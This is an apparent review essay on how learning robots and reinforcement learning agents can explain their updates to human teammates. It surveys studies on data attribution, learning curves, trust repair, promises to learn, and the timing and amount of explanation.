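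Hu and colleagues found that the experiences that most harmed an agent's learning tended to be those where it had misjudged how good an action was. In one navigation task, an agent moved away from its goal and still treated the move as a success. An explanation based on records of such experiences could warn a developer that the agent is learning the wrong lesson.

The experiences behind a behaviour also change as training goes on. Hu and colleagues followed a simulated car as it learned to slow down when it was close behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential experiences were ones where slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, regardless of the traffic. Later, most came from situations similar to the one being explained. Near the end of learning, most influence scores were close to zero and the ranking was largely noise. An agent that always presents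 its highest-scoring experience as the reason for a change would therefore give a sensible example in the middle of training but might give an arbitrary one at the end.

These scores cover only one round of training, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't clearly show what would have happened without a given experience. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question. It defines an experience's influence as the difference made by removing one use of it from training and rerunning all later rounds, including the collection of new experience. Doing this for every record would take far too long, so the paper estimates the result. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some experiences that looked harmful within one round turned out to help over several.

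Liu and colleagues tested their estimates on two simulated walking robots by removing groups of experiences and retraining. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects was only 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the groups by estimated effect gave the same order as ranking them by measured effect. An older method that ignores later training had correlations of 0.06 and 0.14.

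Even such weak estimates can improve training. When Liu and colleagues used them to discard harmful experiences, agents needed about 43% less new experience on average to reach the same performance. Some of the discarded records were probably useful. Such errors matter little when a program is filtering thousands of records, but much more when the agent names one experience to a teammate as the reason it changed.

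Sometimes no single experience explains an agent's decision. The model-based scouting robot can check this exactly by removing one of the four misses from its counts. The estimated miss rate then falls to 4/14, which puts the chance of a threat at 22%, the point where wearing gear and going without it are equally good choices. Removing any of the four misses has the same effect, so singling one out would mislead the robot's teammate.

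### When one experience leads to the next

Attribution is harder in RL because an early experience affects what the agent does next, and therefore what it learns from later. Suppose the model-free robot never declares an empty-looking building dangerous until an injury leads it to try. Over the next few buildings, it learns that gear adds only 40 seconds. To find out how much the injury mattered, a developer removes it from the log and retrains the robot on the remaining records. The robot still learns from the later records that gear adds little time, so the injury seems unimportant. But without the injury, the robot might never have tried declaring such buildings dangerous, and those records wouldn't exist.

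*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes replaying a fixed log in this way from letting the changed agent collect new experience, and proves that the two can give opposite answers even in a task with only two rounds. Replay may make an experience look harmful when it actually helped the agent by prompting a more useful choice in the next round. The paper also proves that replay can't recover an experience's true influence in general, even with complete information about how the agent would respond to every possible log.

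The records are enough if, for example, the agent affects its later experience only through its actions, its rule for choosing them is known, and the log covers everything the changed agent might do. A human teammate could break the first of these conditions. If she chooses which building to visit next after seeing the robot's confidence display, then the display, and not just the robot's declarations, affects what the robot experiences next. The log would have to include what the display showed her.

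Rege also shows that the gap between replay and the true influence is small when the agent learns slowly and keeps some chance of trying every action. This fits a result from Liu and colleagues, whose estimates barely changed when they included the effect on later experience. But they ran that test over only two rounds of training, so the agents had little time to end up with different experiences.

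Unless a developer has retrained the agent without a particular experience, the agent should claim only that the experience contributed to a change in its behavior. For example, "This injury is one of the experiences that pushed me towards the new advice" is easier to defend than "I changed because of this injury."

### Learning curves

A learning curve, which plots an agent's results over time, is the simplest way to show the agent's record so far. It can show whether progress has been smooth and whether it has levelled off. But the impression it gives depends on what the designer chooses to plot.

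Suppose the camera does miss a third of the gunmen in the district where half the buildings hold them. When the scouting robot starts calling every building dangerous, its accuracy falls from about 83% to 50%, but the average time lost per building falls from about 43 seconds to 40. Only a curve of time lost would show this change as an improvement.

Scores from short missions also vary a lot by chance. A robot whose accuracy stays at 80% will get 13 or more of 15 buildings right in about 40% of missions, and 11 or fewer in about 35%. A rise from 11 to 13 between two missions therefore does not show that the robot has learned anything.

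A lasting rise may still have another cause, such as easier buildings or a teammate who gives better reports. To check, a designer can run the saved old policy on the same recorded buildings as the new one. If the old policy also does better than it used to, the buildings have become easier. This test works for the scouting robot because its declaration doesn't change what is inside a building. For an agent whose actions affect what it encounters next, the designer would need a simulator.

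### Interfaces that show learning

People can also learn about a robot by watching it. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) calls this implicit communication. If someone corrects a robot arm and it moves differently straight away, they can see how it interpreted the correction. If the arm collects many corrections and learns from them all at once, the person may not be able to tell which one caused the change. A designer can make the cause of a change easier to see by having the robot learn in smaller steps.

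Explicit communication adds a signal that summarizes what the robot has learned. Its forms include text, pictures on a screen, lights on the robot, sounds, vibrations, and augmented reality (AR), in which a headset overlays images on the real surroundings. Habibian and colleagues suggest visual displays for detailed information that changes continuously, such as a planned path, and sound and touch for occasional alerts, such as a warning that the robot is unsure. For the scouting robot, a map could shade the districts where its advice has changed, and a wristband could vibrate when the team enters one.

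More elaborate explanations don't always help people spot a robot's errors. In one experiment the review describes, people who saw a robot's simulated movements in AR made as many mistakes in spotting faulty ones as people who used a screen, although they preferred AR. In another, people identified errors in a robot's policy more accurately with short spoken explanations than with longer ones.

Habibian and colleagues also ran their own study, in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a small chair. The arm started with an incomplete grasp of the task, and participants moved it by hand when it went wrong. Each person taught it in three ways:

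- **Movement only.** They could judge what the arm had learned only by watching it.
- **Screen.** A monitor showed the points the arm had learned to reach, in green if it was confident and red if it was unsure.
- **AR and touch.** A headset showed the same points in the room, and a wristband squeezed when the arm approached one it was unsure about.

When participants saw only the arm's movement, they misread which chair leg it was working on 35% of the time, so they corrected a step it wasn't attempting. This never happened with the screen or the headset. The arm also learned to place parts more accurately with the screen than with movement alone, and most accurately with AR and touch. Participants preferred both displays to movement alone, though some disliked looking away from the arm to check the screen and others found the headset heavy. Their trust ratings were significantly higher only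 with the screen.

The study was small. Its displays showed the arm's next step and its confidence together, so either could have produced the benefit. They also showed what the arm had learned so far, but not what had changed or which correction had caused the change. The results support showing people the current state of a robot's learning, but the study didn't test a full explanation of that learning.

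The confidence signal can be wrong too. The arm trained several copies of its policy on the same corrections, each from a different random starting point, and treated similar proposed movements as a sign of confidence. If a teacher misunderstood the arm and kept guiding it to the wrong leg, all the copies could learn the same mistake and agree on it, and the screen would show the wrong movement in green.

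## Does telling teammates about learning keep or restore their trust?

After the scouting robot misses a gunman, it could promise to learn from the mistake: "I will do better next time." Once it has updated its model, it could describe what it learned: "I have raised my camera's estimated miss rate from 10% to 33%." Or it could say nothing and let its teammate find out on the next mission whether it has improved.

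A promise doesn't tell the teammate what the robot can do now. She can check a description of what it has learned against what happens in later buildings. Improvement she sees herself is direct evidence about the robot's performance, although she may mistake a lucky mission for progress. Most experiments have tested promises or visible improvement, usually with a machine that learned nothing.

### A promise to update

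In *Is It My Looks?*, Wang and colleagues tested a promise to learn with 61 students at a US military school. Each student went on eight missions of 15 buildings, each with a different robot that misjudged three of the buildings. The eight robots, whose order varied, covered every combination of three features: a machine-like or dog-like body, a confidence figure or no explanation, and whether the robot admitted each error or didn't mention it. Because every student worked with every version, differences between trusting and suspicious people can't explain the results.

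After each mistake, half of the robots said that their assessment had been wrong and added, "I will update my algorithms when we return to base after the mission." The researchers expected this to raise trust by showing that the robot could recognize its limits and had a way to overcome them. On average, these statements made no significant difference to students' trust, sense of understanding, compliance, correct decisions, or ability to name the robot's faulty part.

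The students' ratings of the robot's ability, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest that the promise might have helped a little when the robot gave no explanation:

| | No explanation | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Silent about errors | 2.86 | 5.09 |
| Admitted errors and promised to learn | 3.13 | 5.05 |

Trust was 0.27 points higher with the promise when the agent gave no explanation, and 0.04 points lower when it gave one. A test of whether these two changes differed gave p = 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Wang and colleagues call this result marginally significant when they report it but significant in their discussion, where they suggest that the promise restored some trust and perhaps some hope. Even if the effect is real, it is small compared with that of confidence figures, which raised the average rating from 2.99 to 5.07.

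The students moved on to a different robot after each mission, so they never saw one keep its promise. Wang and colleagues consider this a possible reason the promise had so little effect.

The promise also gave students no reason to change their behaviour. The robot would update only after the mission, so its remaining recommendations were no more reliable than its earlier ones. A student with calibrated trust would have kept following it as before. If the promise had made students follow more of its advice, right and wrong alike, that would have been a sign of overtrust.

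The experiment also can't separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the admission that came with it. Students probably learned little from the admission, since anyone who had gone in without gear and met a gunman already knew that the robot had been wrong.

### Better decisions and worse diagnosis

The confidence figures had much larger effects on behaviour. Compliance fell from 89.3% to 78.9%, while correct decisions rose from 69% to 85.1%. Wang and colleagues point out that 78.9% is close to the robot's accuracy of 80%, but such a match doesn't prove calibration, as the earlier example of the random follower showed. Considering compliance and correct decisions together gives a better test.

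As before, let *a* and *b* be the shares of right and wrong advice that students followed, and suppose that a correct decision means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Then

compliance = 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*

correct decisions = 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *b*).

Adding the two equations gives *a*, and subtracting the second from the first gives *b*:

*a* = (compliance + correct decisions − 0.2) / 1.6

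*b* = (compliance − correct decisions + 0.2) / 0.4.

| | No explanation | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (*a*) | (0.893 + 0.690 − 0.2) / 1.6 ≈ 86% | (0.789 + 0.851 − 0.2) / 1.6 = 90% |
| Wrong advice followed (*b*) | (0.893 − 0.690 + 0.2) / 0.4 ≈ 101% | (0.789 − 0.851 + 0.2) / 0.4 ≈ 35% |

The equations fit the data only roughly, since they give an impossible 101% as the share of wrong advice that students followed. Rounding could account for the extra 1%. Wang and colleagues may also define a correct decision differently from the equations, because they describe it as one "ending in safety". By that definition, a student who wore gear in a building that the robot had rightly called safe made a correct decision, but the equations count it as a mistake.

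By either definition, students without confidence figures must have followed nearly all the wrong advice. Under their definition, 31% of decisions made without an explanation would have ended in injury. Wrong advice could account for at most 20 of those percentage points, so the other 11 would have to come from students who ignored correct warnings. But students ignored only 10.7% of recommendations in total.

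These students would have made 80% of their decisions correctly by following every recommendation, but they did worse. When they overruled the robot, it was almost always right. Students who saw confidence figures overruled about two of the robot's three mistakes per mission. As in the 2016 experiment, conflicting sensor readings lowered the robot's confidence when it was wrong.

If an empty promise persuaded a teammate to follow three mistaken "safe" declarations, the injuries would therefore use up 540 of the mission's 600 seconds.

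However, confidence figures made students worse at diagnosing the robot. When the researchers asked after each mission which parts needed repair, students who saw the figures scored an average of 0.275 out of 1, compared with 0.414 for students who got no explanation. Yet the students who saw the figures rated their understanding of the robot higher, at 3.65 out of 7 compared with 2.75. Wang and colleagues suggest that these students relied on the figures without thinking about where the recommendations came from, while the others had to work out for themselves what was wrong.

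This could become a problem once the robot learns, because a teammate who doesn't know that the camera is faulty can't judge whether an update has dealt with the fault. The robot would help her by describing its new miss rate. A promise to "update my algorithms" doesn't help, because it doesn't mention the camera.

### Apologies and repeated mistakes

Robots can respond to mistakes in other ways. In one experiment described by the University of Michigan School of Information, 164 people worked with a robot that loaded boxes and deliberately picked some wrong ones. The robot then gave one of four responses:

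- **Apology:** "I'm sorry I got the wrong box."
- **Denial:** "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong."
- **Explanation:** "I see that was the wrong serial number."
- **Promise:** "I'll do better next time and get the right box."

Even the explanation here only identifies the error. It leaves out why the robot misread the number and whether it would do so again, so it isn't a learning explanation.

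Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan tested the same four strategies over repeated mistakes with 240 people. Wadley reports in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* that none of the strategies fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes. Robert thinks there may be a limit to how often trust can recover.

Whether incomplete recovery is a problem depends on whether the robot has improved. Three mistakes are evidence that it is less reliable than people first thought. If it hasn't improved, their trust should stay below its original level, and a strategy that fully restored that trust would make them rely on the robot too much. Esterwood therefore advises that robots check that they have mastered a new task before they try to repair trust.

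But people may refuse to rely on a robot that has improved. The University of Michigan School of Information reports Esterwood's concern that such a robot may never get the chance to do better. Robert adds that people may work around it, which can lower their own performance. The robot would then have no way to show them that they should trust it again.

A promise also carries a risk that an apology doesn't, because the robot can break it. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) studied apologies and denials after a robot broke a promise in a competitive game. They examined whether trust recovered differently when the robot presented the incident as a failure of competence or of integrity, as earlier psychological research had found. A scouting robot that promises to improve and then misses another gunman may seem dishonest as well as inaccurate.

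The timing of a repair matters too. Wang and colleagues cite 2015 work by Robinette, Howard and Wagner as evidence that robots must act promptly to maintain trust. The robot in Wang and colleagues' study responded to each mistake during the mission but was not updated until afterwards. For a learning robot, therefore, both the delay before it responds and the delay before it changes matter. If its response raises trust before the update has improved its performance, its teammate will trust it too much in the meantime.

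### Correcting a mistake on the spot

A robot can avoid that gap by correcting its mistake immediately. In *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2021) showed 252 people short videos of a simulated robot arm serving water in a kitchen or picking up a faulty gear in a factory. In each of four tasks, the arm started to make a mistake, such as reaching for the wrong place. Participants typed a warning and rated their trust from 1 to 5, then watched the arm correct itself and rated their trust again.

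Average trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.2 in the kitchen and from about 1.6 to 4.2 in the factory. Luo and colleagues report that trust recovered to 73% of its initial level, but that initial level was preset, because nobody rated the robot before its mistake. The instructions also suggested that participants choose "distrust" or "completely distrust" in response to an example, which may have lowered the first ratings. Every participant saw the corrections, so we can't tell how much trust would have recovered without them.

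The increase may also have been too large. The videos showed successful corrections in all four tasks, but the researchers calculated that their system would correct a mistake only about 67% of the time. Someone who relied on the videos would expect too much from it.

The experiment did not require the robot arm to remember its mistake. A person had to notice the error and warn the arm, which could have made the same error on the next attempt. People saw that the arm could respond to a correction, but not that it would need fewer corrections in future.

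### Watching an algorithm improve

*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people would follow an adviser more after seeing it improve. The researchers asked 452 people in the United States to forecast how many calls a call centre would receive on particular days. Participants had six clues, such as the day of the week and recent sales, and knew that an average day brought 5,000 calls. They made eight practice forecasts, learning the true number after each one, and then a ninth whose accuracy affected their pay.

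The adviser was either "Prediction Software" or an "Industry Expert". Some people received its advice only for the ninth forecast, while others also saw its forecasts during practice. Among those who saw the practice forecasts, some had an adviser whose error stayed around 5.5% throughout, and the rest had one whose error fell in every round, from 12.0% to 4.5%.

Berger and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first answer towards the advice:

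weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast).

Someone who first says 5,000, receives the advice 6,000 and settles on 5,400 gives the advice a weight of 40%. The average weights on the ninth forecast were:

| What people had seen of the adviser | Industry expert | Prediction software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Steady errors | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Falling errors | 54.9% | 63.6% |

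People relied much less on the software after seeing it make steady errors. They relied significantly more on software that had improved than on software with steady errors, even though the improving software's average error over the eight rounds was higher (6.3% against 5.5%). Both versions had an error of 4.5% in the last practice round, so the latest result doesn't explain the difference. People seem to have responded to the direction of change. Seeing errors reduced reliance less when the software improved, but people gave it no more weight than when they hadn't seen it perform. Improvement did not increase reliance on the human expert.

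Was the extra reliance on the improving software justified? If a person's errors and the software's are independent, the best weight for the advice is approximately

(person's error)² / [(person's error)² + (software's error)²].

In a pretest, people's own forecasts were off by 5.5% on average. If the software's next error was also likely to be 5.5%, the best weight to give its advice would be 50%. If it was likely to be 4.5%, the best weight would be 5.5² / (5.5² + 4.5²) ≈ 60%. By this estimate, the 63.6% weight people gave the improving software was about right, and the 39.9% they gave the steady software was too low. But the calculation assumes that the errors in the two forecasts were independent, and they probably weren't, because both forecasts used the same clues. The experiment was also about how much weight people gave the advice, and doesn't establish that their final forecasts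 were more accurate.

The software didn't really learn, because Berger and colleagues scripted its errors to shrink every round, whereas a real learning agent may get worse for a while. They acknowledge this and say that little is known about how bad an adviser's early advice can be before people lose confidence in it for good.

By contrast, trust fell in the colour task by Rittenberg and colleagues even as the aid became perfect. Feedback may partly explain the difference, since only the call centre participants learned the right answers. The aid in the colour task also started much worse, and the researchers measured trust with ratings instead of behaviour.

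A scouting robot's improvement would be harder to see than the software's, because each of the robot's declarations is either right or wrong, whereas people could see how far off each of the software's forecasts had been. If an update cut the robot's mistakes in 15 buildings from three to two, a teammate could easily miss the change or put it down to luck.

*No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) compared how people judge humans and AI systems that perform consistently well or improve over time. Across several experiments with 905 participants, people's preference for humans shrank significantly when both improved. This was true for tattoo design, law, logistics and sales. The researchers suggest emphasizing AI's improvement to increase acceptance. This could help when people wrongly reject a system, but a general preference for AI doesn't help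 people decide which of its answers to accept.

### When the reasons change but the advice doesn't

An update can change an agent's explanations as well as its performance. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) separated the two by retraining AI models to give the same recommendations for different reasons.

In each of their three experiments, participants judged 15 cases with recommendations from a model, heard that the model was being updated, and then judged 15 more. They saw the two features that had most influenced each recommendation. Everyone started with the same model. After the update, one group saw exactly the features that the old model would have highlighted, another saw partly different ones, and a third saw almost entirely different ones. The researchers chose the later cases so that all three groups received the same recommendations.

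In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most knew little about. The new explanations did not reliably change how often people agreed with the model or how much they said they trusted it.

In the other two experiments, the model predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans, a task where people have some idea of what should matter. For 394 people, the explanations at first listed features that seemed irrelevant, such as the borrower's state or the month of the loan, and the largest update replaced them with sensible ones, such as income and credit score. For another 412 people, the order was reversed. Again, the changes had no reliable effect on how often people agreed with the model, but stated trust tended to rise when the explanations became more sensible and fall when they became less so.

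Across all participants, these differences in trust were about a quarter of a standard deviation or less, and the uncertainty ranges just included zero. The differences were clearer among people who had correctly learned the old model's patterns. For them, the differences were about half a standard deviation in each direction, and the ranges excluded zero.

People also used the explanations to guess how accurate the new model was. In all three experiments, those who noticed a bigger change in the explanations thought accuracy had improved more. They had no good reason to think so, since every group received the same recommendations and nobody learned the correct answers. Wang and Yin suspect that people assume updates improve a model, as they do with new versions of a product, and treat a bigger change as a bigger improvement. This resembles what Solomon and colleagues found when people chose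 between an agent's old and new policies.

Studies disagree on whether people expect machines to learn. Wang and Yin cite a finding that novices may expect an AI model to correct its own errors. Berger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants believed humans were much better than algorithms at learning from mistakes. A promise to learn might add little for users who already expect the machine to improve, and seem implausible to users who doubt that algorithms learn well.

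These results suggest that a teammate may judge a learning explanation by how sensible it sounds. If the scouting robot reports that its camera fails in dark buildings, she will probably believe it. If it reports that the camera fails in buildings with blue doors, she may trust the robot less, even if the pattern is real because, say, blue paint confuses its image processing. She can't tell from either reaction whether the robot's next declaration is right.

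Wang and Yin recommend highlighting the parts of an explanation that have changed and saying why they changed. Their experiments didn't test this. Participants knew there had been an update but had to work out the difference for themselves.

### Training the robot yourself

Yurkovich (2020), in *This Is My Robot*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tested whether people trust an agent more when they train it and can see its learning firsthand. Forty participants first played a video game about a small ground vehicle. One group used the game to learn what the vehicle could do, and the other used it to train the vehicle's behaviour. Both groups then worked with a real vehicle while doing a separate visual task, on the idea that people who trust a vehicle can spend less attention on watching it.

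The groups did not differ significantly in measured trust or in performance on the second task. The group that trained the vehicle spent significantly longer on the game, and Yurkovich reports a trend in whether people chose autonomous or remote control. He suggests that people may prefer a vehicle they have trained themselves. But the extra time could also mean that training took longer than learning the vehicle's capabilities.

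With only 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also used a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden person makes some of the decisions that appear to come from the machine, so the real vehicle may not have behaved as its users had trained it to. If so, the study tested the effect of believing they had trained a robot more than the effect of seeing their training work.

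Wang and Yin describe research by Honeycutt and colleagues which found that giving feedback to improve an AI model may reduce people's trust in it. This may be because people who look for errors to correct find more of them. If those errors are real and the model hasn't yet learned from the feedback, the lower trust may be better calibrated.

People who train a robot may at least learn where it fails. Researchers could test this by asking them to predict which situations the robot will handle badly, and comparing their answers with those of people who only read about its capabilities. A trust questionnaire wouldn't measure this knowledge.

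### Tests with agents that really changed

The robot in *Is It My Looks?* never updated, and Berger and colleagues scripted their software's progress. Luo and colleagues showed corrections within a single task. Wang and Yin retrained their models but deliberately kept the recommendations the same. None of these experiments can show how people respond when an agent says it has learned something and then acts on it.

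The experiment with the model-free scouting robot comes closest to answering this question, because the robot's policy changed during the mission. The group that heard both the robot's reasons and what it had learned made more correct decisions than the group that heard only its reasons.

Both groups worked with a learning robot, so the chance to watch it improve doesn't by itself explain why one group did better. The robot's statements about its learning were also much easier to check than a promise to update after the mission. If it said it would no longer call a building safe after certain readings, participants could see whether that was true a few buildings later. But the robot also admitted its errors when it made these predictions, and that could have helped too.

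The chair-assembly study by Habibian and colleagues also used a robot that really learned, but its displays didn't show what had changed.

To find out whether a description of learning calibrates trust, researchers would need to vary what the robot says separately from whether it improves:

| | Robot describes an improvement | Robot says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy improves | Teammates should follow the newly correct advice sooner | Teammates have to notice the improvement themselves |
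| Policy stays the same | Teammates should not follow more wrong advice for long | Comparison group |

The bottom-left group matters most. Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations could raise trust almost as much as real ones, and a false report of learning might do the same. If people relied on the robot just as much whether or not it had improved, its description would have raised their trust without calibrating it. If they stopped relying on it after it repeated its old mistakes, the experiment could measure how many mistakes that took and how much harder it then was to convince them of a real improvement.

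## When should a team hear about learning, and when about behaviour?

No study has yet varied what a robot says about its learning independently of whether the robot improves, so designers have to choose between explanations on weaker evidence. The explanations also have to fit the time a team has. In the scouting task, a ten-second explanation at each of 15 doors would take 150 seconds, a quarter of the mission.

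A behaviour explanation helps with the decision at hand, but it describes only the current policy. In the earlier example, the robot raised its estimate of the camera's miss rate from 10% to 33%. This raised the estimated chance that a gunman was present when the camera detected none from 9% to 25%. The robot's advice changed from "safe" to "dangerous", so a teammate who had learned the old rule from its explanations now had the wrong one.

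A learning explanation shows her which rule to replace. How much time that saves depends on what she would do without it. Suppose she would dismiss the new warnings as overcautious. Each warning she accepts instead saves about five seconds on average, because gear takes 40 seconds and going in without it would lose 45. A 20-second explanation during the mission saves time overall only if it changes her decision at more than four buildings. In a district where 30% of buildings hold gunmen, it never saves time, because the robot's advice there is the same as before.

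Explanations of learning can also make an agent look unstable. After this update, three detections in a row would lower the estimate to 28%, and the robot would return to its old advice. One more miss would raise the estimate to 6/19, or 32%, and the advice would change again. The robot could truthfully announce three reversals over nine gunmen. Its teammate might decide that it is unreliable, even though the two declarations differ by less than a second on average at an estimate of 28%.

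### During the mission or outside it?

In 2022, the National Academies recorded a disagreement about when to inform operators. One side, which includes Endsley, wants more information displayed in real time because learning systems will leave operators with outdated mental models. The other side expects operators to be too overloaded to use that information in real time, and would move it to briefings and debriefings. The committee also leaves open whether people should receive such information continuously, in sequence or on demand.

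Some evidence supports real-time displays. The National Academies describe a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which an agent helped people manage several unmanned vehicles. When the agent showed its reasoning as well as its plans, correct use of its suggestions rose by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct use by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%. People became better at noticing bad suggestions, which is evidence of better calibration and not just higher compliance.

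The evidence on workload is mixed. In several experiments, including Mercado's, people did not feel busier with more transparent displays, but in at least one, information about uncertainty increased workload. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations took 3.55 minutes per scenario and people without them took 3.68, a difference that was not significant. But those participants watched a video, studied images and wrote out their answers in their own time, so we can infer little from this about someone who has to act while the explanation arrives.

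Timing messages well may reduce the demands on a teammate's attention. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tested a robot that learned when to alert a person who was busy classifying objects. The learned alerts reduced interruptions and the person's workload, and the team performed better. Participants found alerts most useful when the other task had their attention. The experiment tested requests for help, not explanations, but it suggests that a few live messages can work where continuous commentary would not.

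A briefing has more room for information that can wait. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) describes a set-up in which an operator watches selected runs of an RL agent before the task. During the task, she can stop the agent and take over for a fixed number of steps whenever she expects it to act badly. A briefing can also check what people have understood. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes methods that start with easy demonstrations of a policy, test people on them, and show more to those who answer wrongly.

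Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, propose an experiment that could help settle the dispute. They are working on a US Air Force system that recommends responses to small drones, and they divide a team's work with it into training, briefing, mission and debriefing. One group would receive transparency information in all four phases, another would receive it in none, and each of the other four would miss it in a different phase. If the group without information during the mission did as well as the group that had it throughout, that would favour giving the information in briefings and debriefings. They report no results, and they warn that some information about the task can't be removed from the mission without making the task itself harder, which would bias the comparison.

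The answer probably also depends on when the agent learns. If its policy can change at any moment, a briefing can go out of date during the mission. If the policy stays fixed until the mission ends, the briefing stays accurate, and the live display can cover only the building in front of the team.

### How much should the agent tell people?

Fallon and Blaha propose setting the amount of information by three main factors: how familiar the user is with the system, how reliable the system is, and how much an error would cost. The amount can range from nothing at all to a prominent display of the system's performance and reasoning. Details that the user can open from a menu fall in between. For a reliable system, their proposal comes to this:

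| | Errors are cheap | Errors are costly |
|---|---|---|
| User is new to the system | High | High |
| User knows the system well | Low | High |

The top row covers a system that other people have already trained. It may be excellent, but its new user lacks the experience with it to know that. The bottom row is based on a comparison with experienced human teams, which often coordinate with few words. An expert who works with a reliable system on a low-stakes task may find extra information distracting. When errors have serious consequences, she may still need to know the reasons for a recommendation, even if she knows the system well.

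Fallon and Blaha do not test this proposal. It is also hard to apply to the scouting team, who need more information when entering a building because an error there is dangerous, but have little time to take it in. The agent could give the declaration and the chance of injury at the door, and the rest only if someone asks.

An update makes an experienced user partly unfamiliar with the system again, even if it improves the system. The proposal therefore implies, though Fallon and Blaha don't say so, that a learning agent should give users more information after an update, but only about the situations where its behaviour has changed.

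Other proposals would adjust the amount of explanation automatically. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) recommends brief summaries when workload is high and detailed explanations when the user's trust is higher. Tying detail to trust seems risky, because a teammate who trusts a good robot too little would receive less of the information that might change her mind. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) treats a person's trust and workload as hidden states in a POMDP, which it proposes to infer from signs such as compliance and response times, and varies the display accordingly. In the scouting task, however, the people who reported the most trust had ignored the robot's mistaken recommendation. A controller that treated this refusal as distrust would underestimate the trust of the teammates who understood the robot best.

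Letting people set the level themselves avoids that inference, but Barber and colleagues warn that it may make miscalibrated trust worse. Someone who trusts a system too much has little reason to ask for more information. The National Academies leave open the question of when automatic adjustment works better than user adjustment.

### Novices and experts

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that the right amount of explanation depends on the person. In its ad hoc teams, whose members hadn't worked together before, a person and a computer-controlled character called a cobot worked together on a house of 89 parts in the video game Minecraft. The cobot could gather and craft materials, but only the person could build.

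The cobot used one small decision tree to guess what the person was doing and another to choose its next action based on that guess. The researchers designed both trees by hand, so the cobot did not learn. But the tree for choosing actions changed across five phases as the house was built, so a teammate's understanding of it could become outdated several times in one session.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase giving the cobot's current status, and the trees with the active path highlighted. They answered questions every two minutes. The explanations made no difference to how well people knew what was happening, which they could already see on the screen. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the cobot's decisions, but only the trees helped them predict what it would do next.

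Better understanding did not always improve the team's performance. In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience first built the house alone, then with the cobot under each of the three conditions. Their solo times fell into two clusters, so the researchers classed the 13 slower builders as novices and the 17 faster ones as experts.

Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with the trees or with no explanation. They were not significantly faster with the trees than with no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without them. Experts who saw only the tree that chose the cobot's actions finished faster than those who saw both trees.

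Paleja and colleagues suggest that the cobot already behaved much as experts expected, so reading about it took experts more time than it saved. If so, an explanation might become worth an expert's attention after an update makes the agent behave unexpectedly. The experiment didn't test this, since it compared displays of the current policy and never announced what had changed.

The groups were small, and the researchers divided them after seeing the solo times. The slowdown among experts was only just statistically significant. "Expert" here means someone who is good at the game. All 30 participants were new to the cobot, so the result doesn't test Fallon and Blaha's proposal, which concerns familiarity with the system. For example, a veteran soldier working with the scouting robot for the first time would be an expert in the task but still unfamiliar with the robot.

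People's ratings alone would not have shown these differences. Novices and experts both rated the cobot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the cobot without explanations, although the trees helped neither group finish sooner. Similarly, *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) found that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved people's perception of the collaboration but not the team's performance.

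### Policies that people can change

A teammate who can edit the agent's policy doesn't need to be told what changed, because she made the change herself. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, with 50 people playing a version of the cooking game Overcooked-AI. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the players to pass each other ingredients. In the other, they could work separately, but dishes that mixed ingredients earned more.

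Ten people worked with each of five kinds of agent:

- **Edited tree.** Between rounds, the person could change the questions in the agent's decision tree and the actions they led to.
- **Retrained tree.** Between rounds, the agent trained for five minutes on recent play and then showed its new tree. If training had made it worse, it kept the old policy.
- **Fixed tree, shown.** The person could study the tree between rounds, but it never changed.
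- **Fixed tree, hidden.** The agent used the same tree, but the person never saw it.
- **Fixed neural network.** The person couldn't inspect the policy, and it never changed.

The readable policies started at a disadvantage. These are the average scores with the simulated partners used in training:

| | Tree | Neural network | Tree's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced cooperation | 315 | 403 | 22% |
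| Optional cooperation | 171 | 295 | 42% |

Making the policy readable may not account for all of this shortfall. The researchers trained the trees with a single partner policy but the networks with a varied population of partners, which may also have helped the networks. The networks were not especially good either. In the second kitchen, a simple hand-written strategy based on sharing ingredients scored 408.

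In the first kitchen, real people did better with the neural network than in any of the four tree conditions. In the second, people who could edit their agent's tree did better than those with a fixed tree, and did not score significantly lower than those with the network. People who could see a fixed tree did not do measurably better than those who couldn't. A teammate may therefore gain little from seeing a policy unless she can change it, although with groups of ten, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

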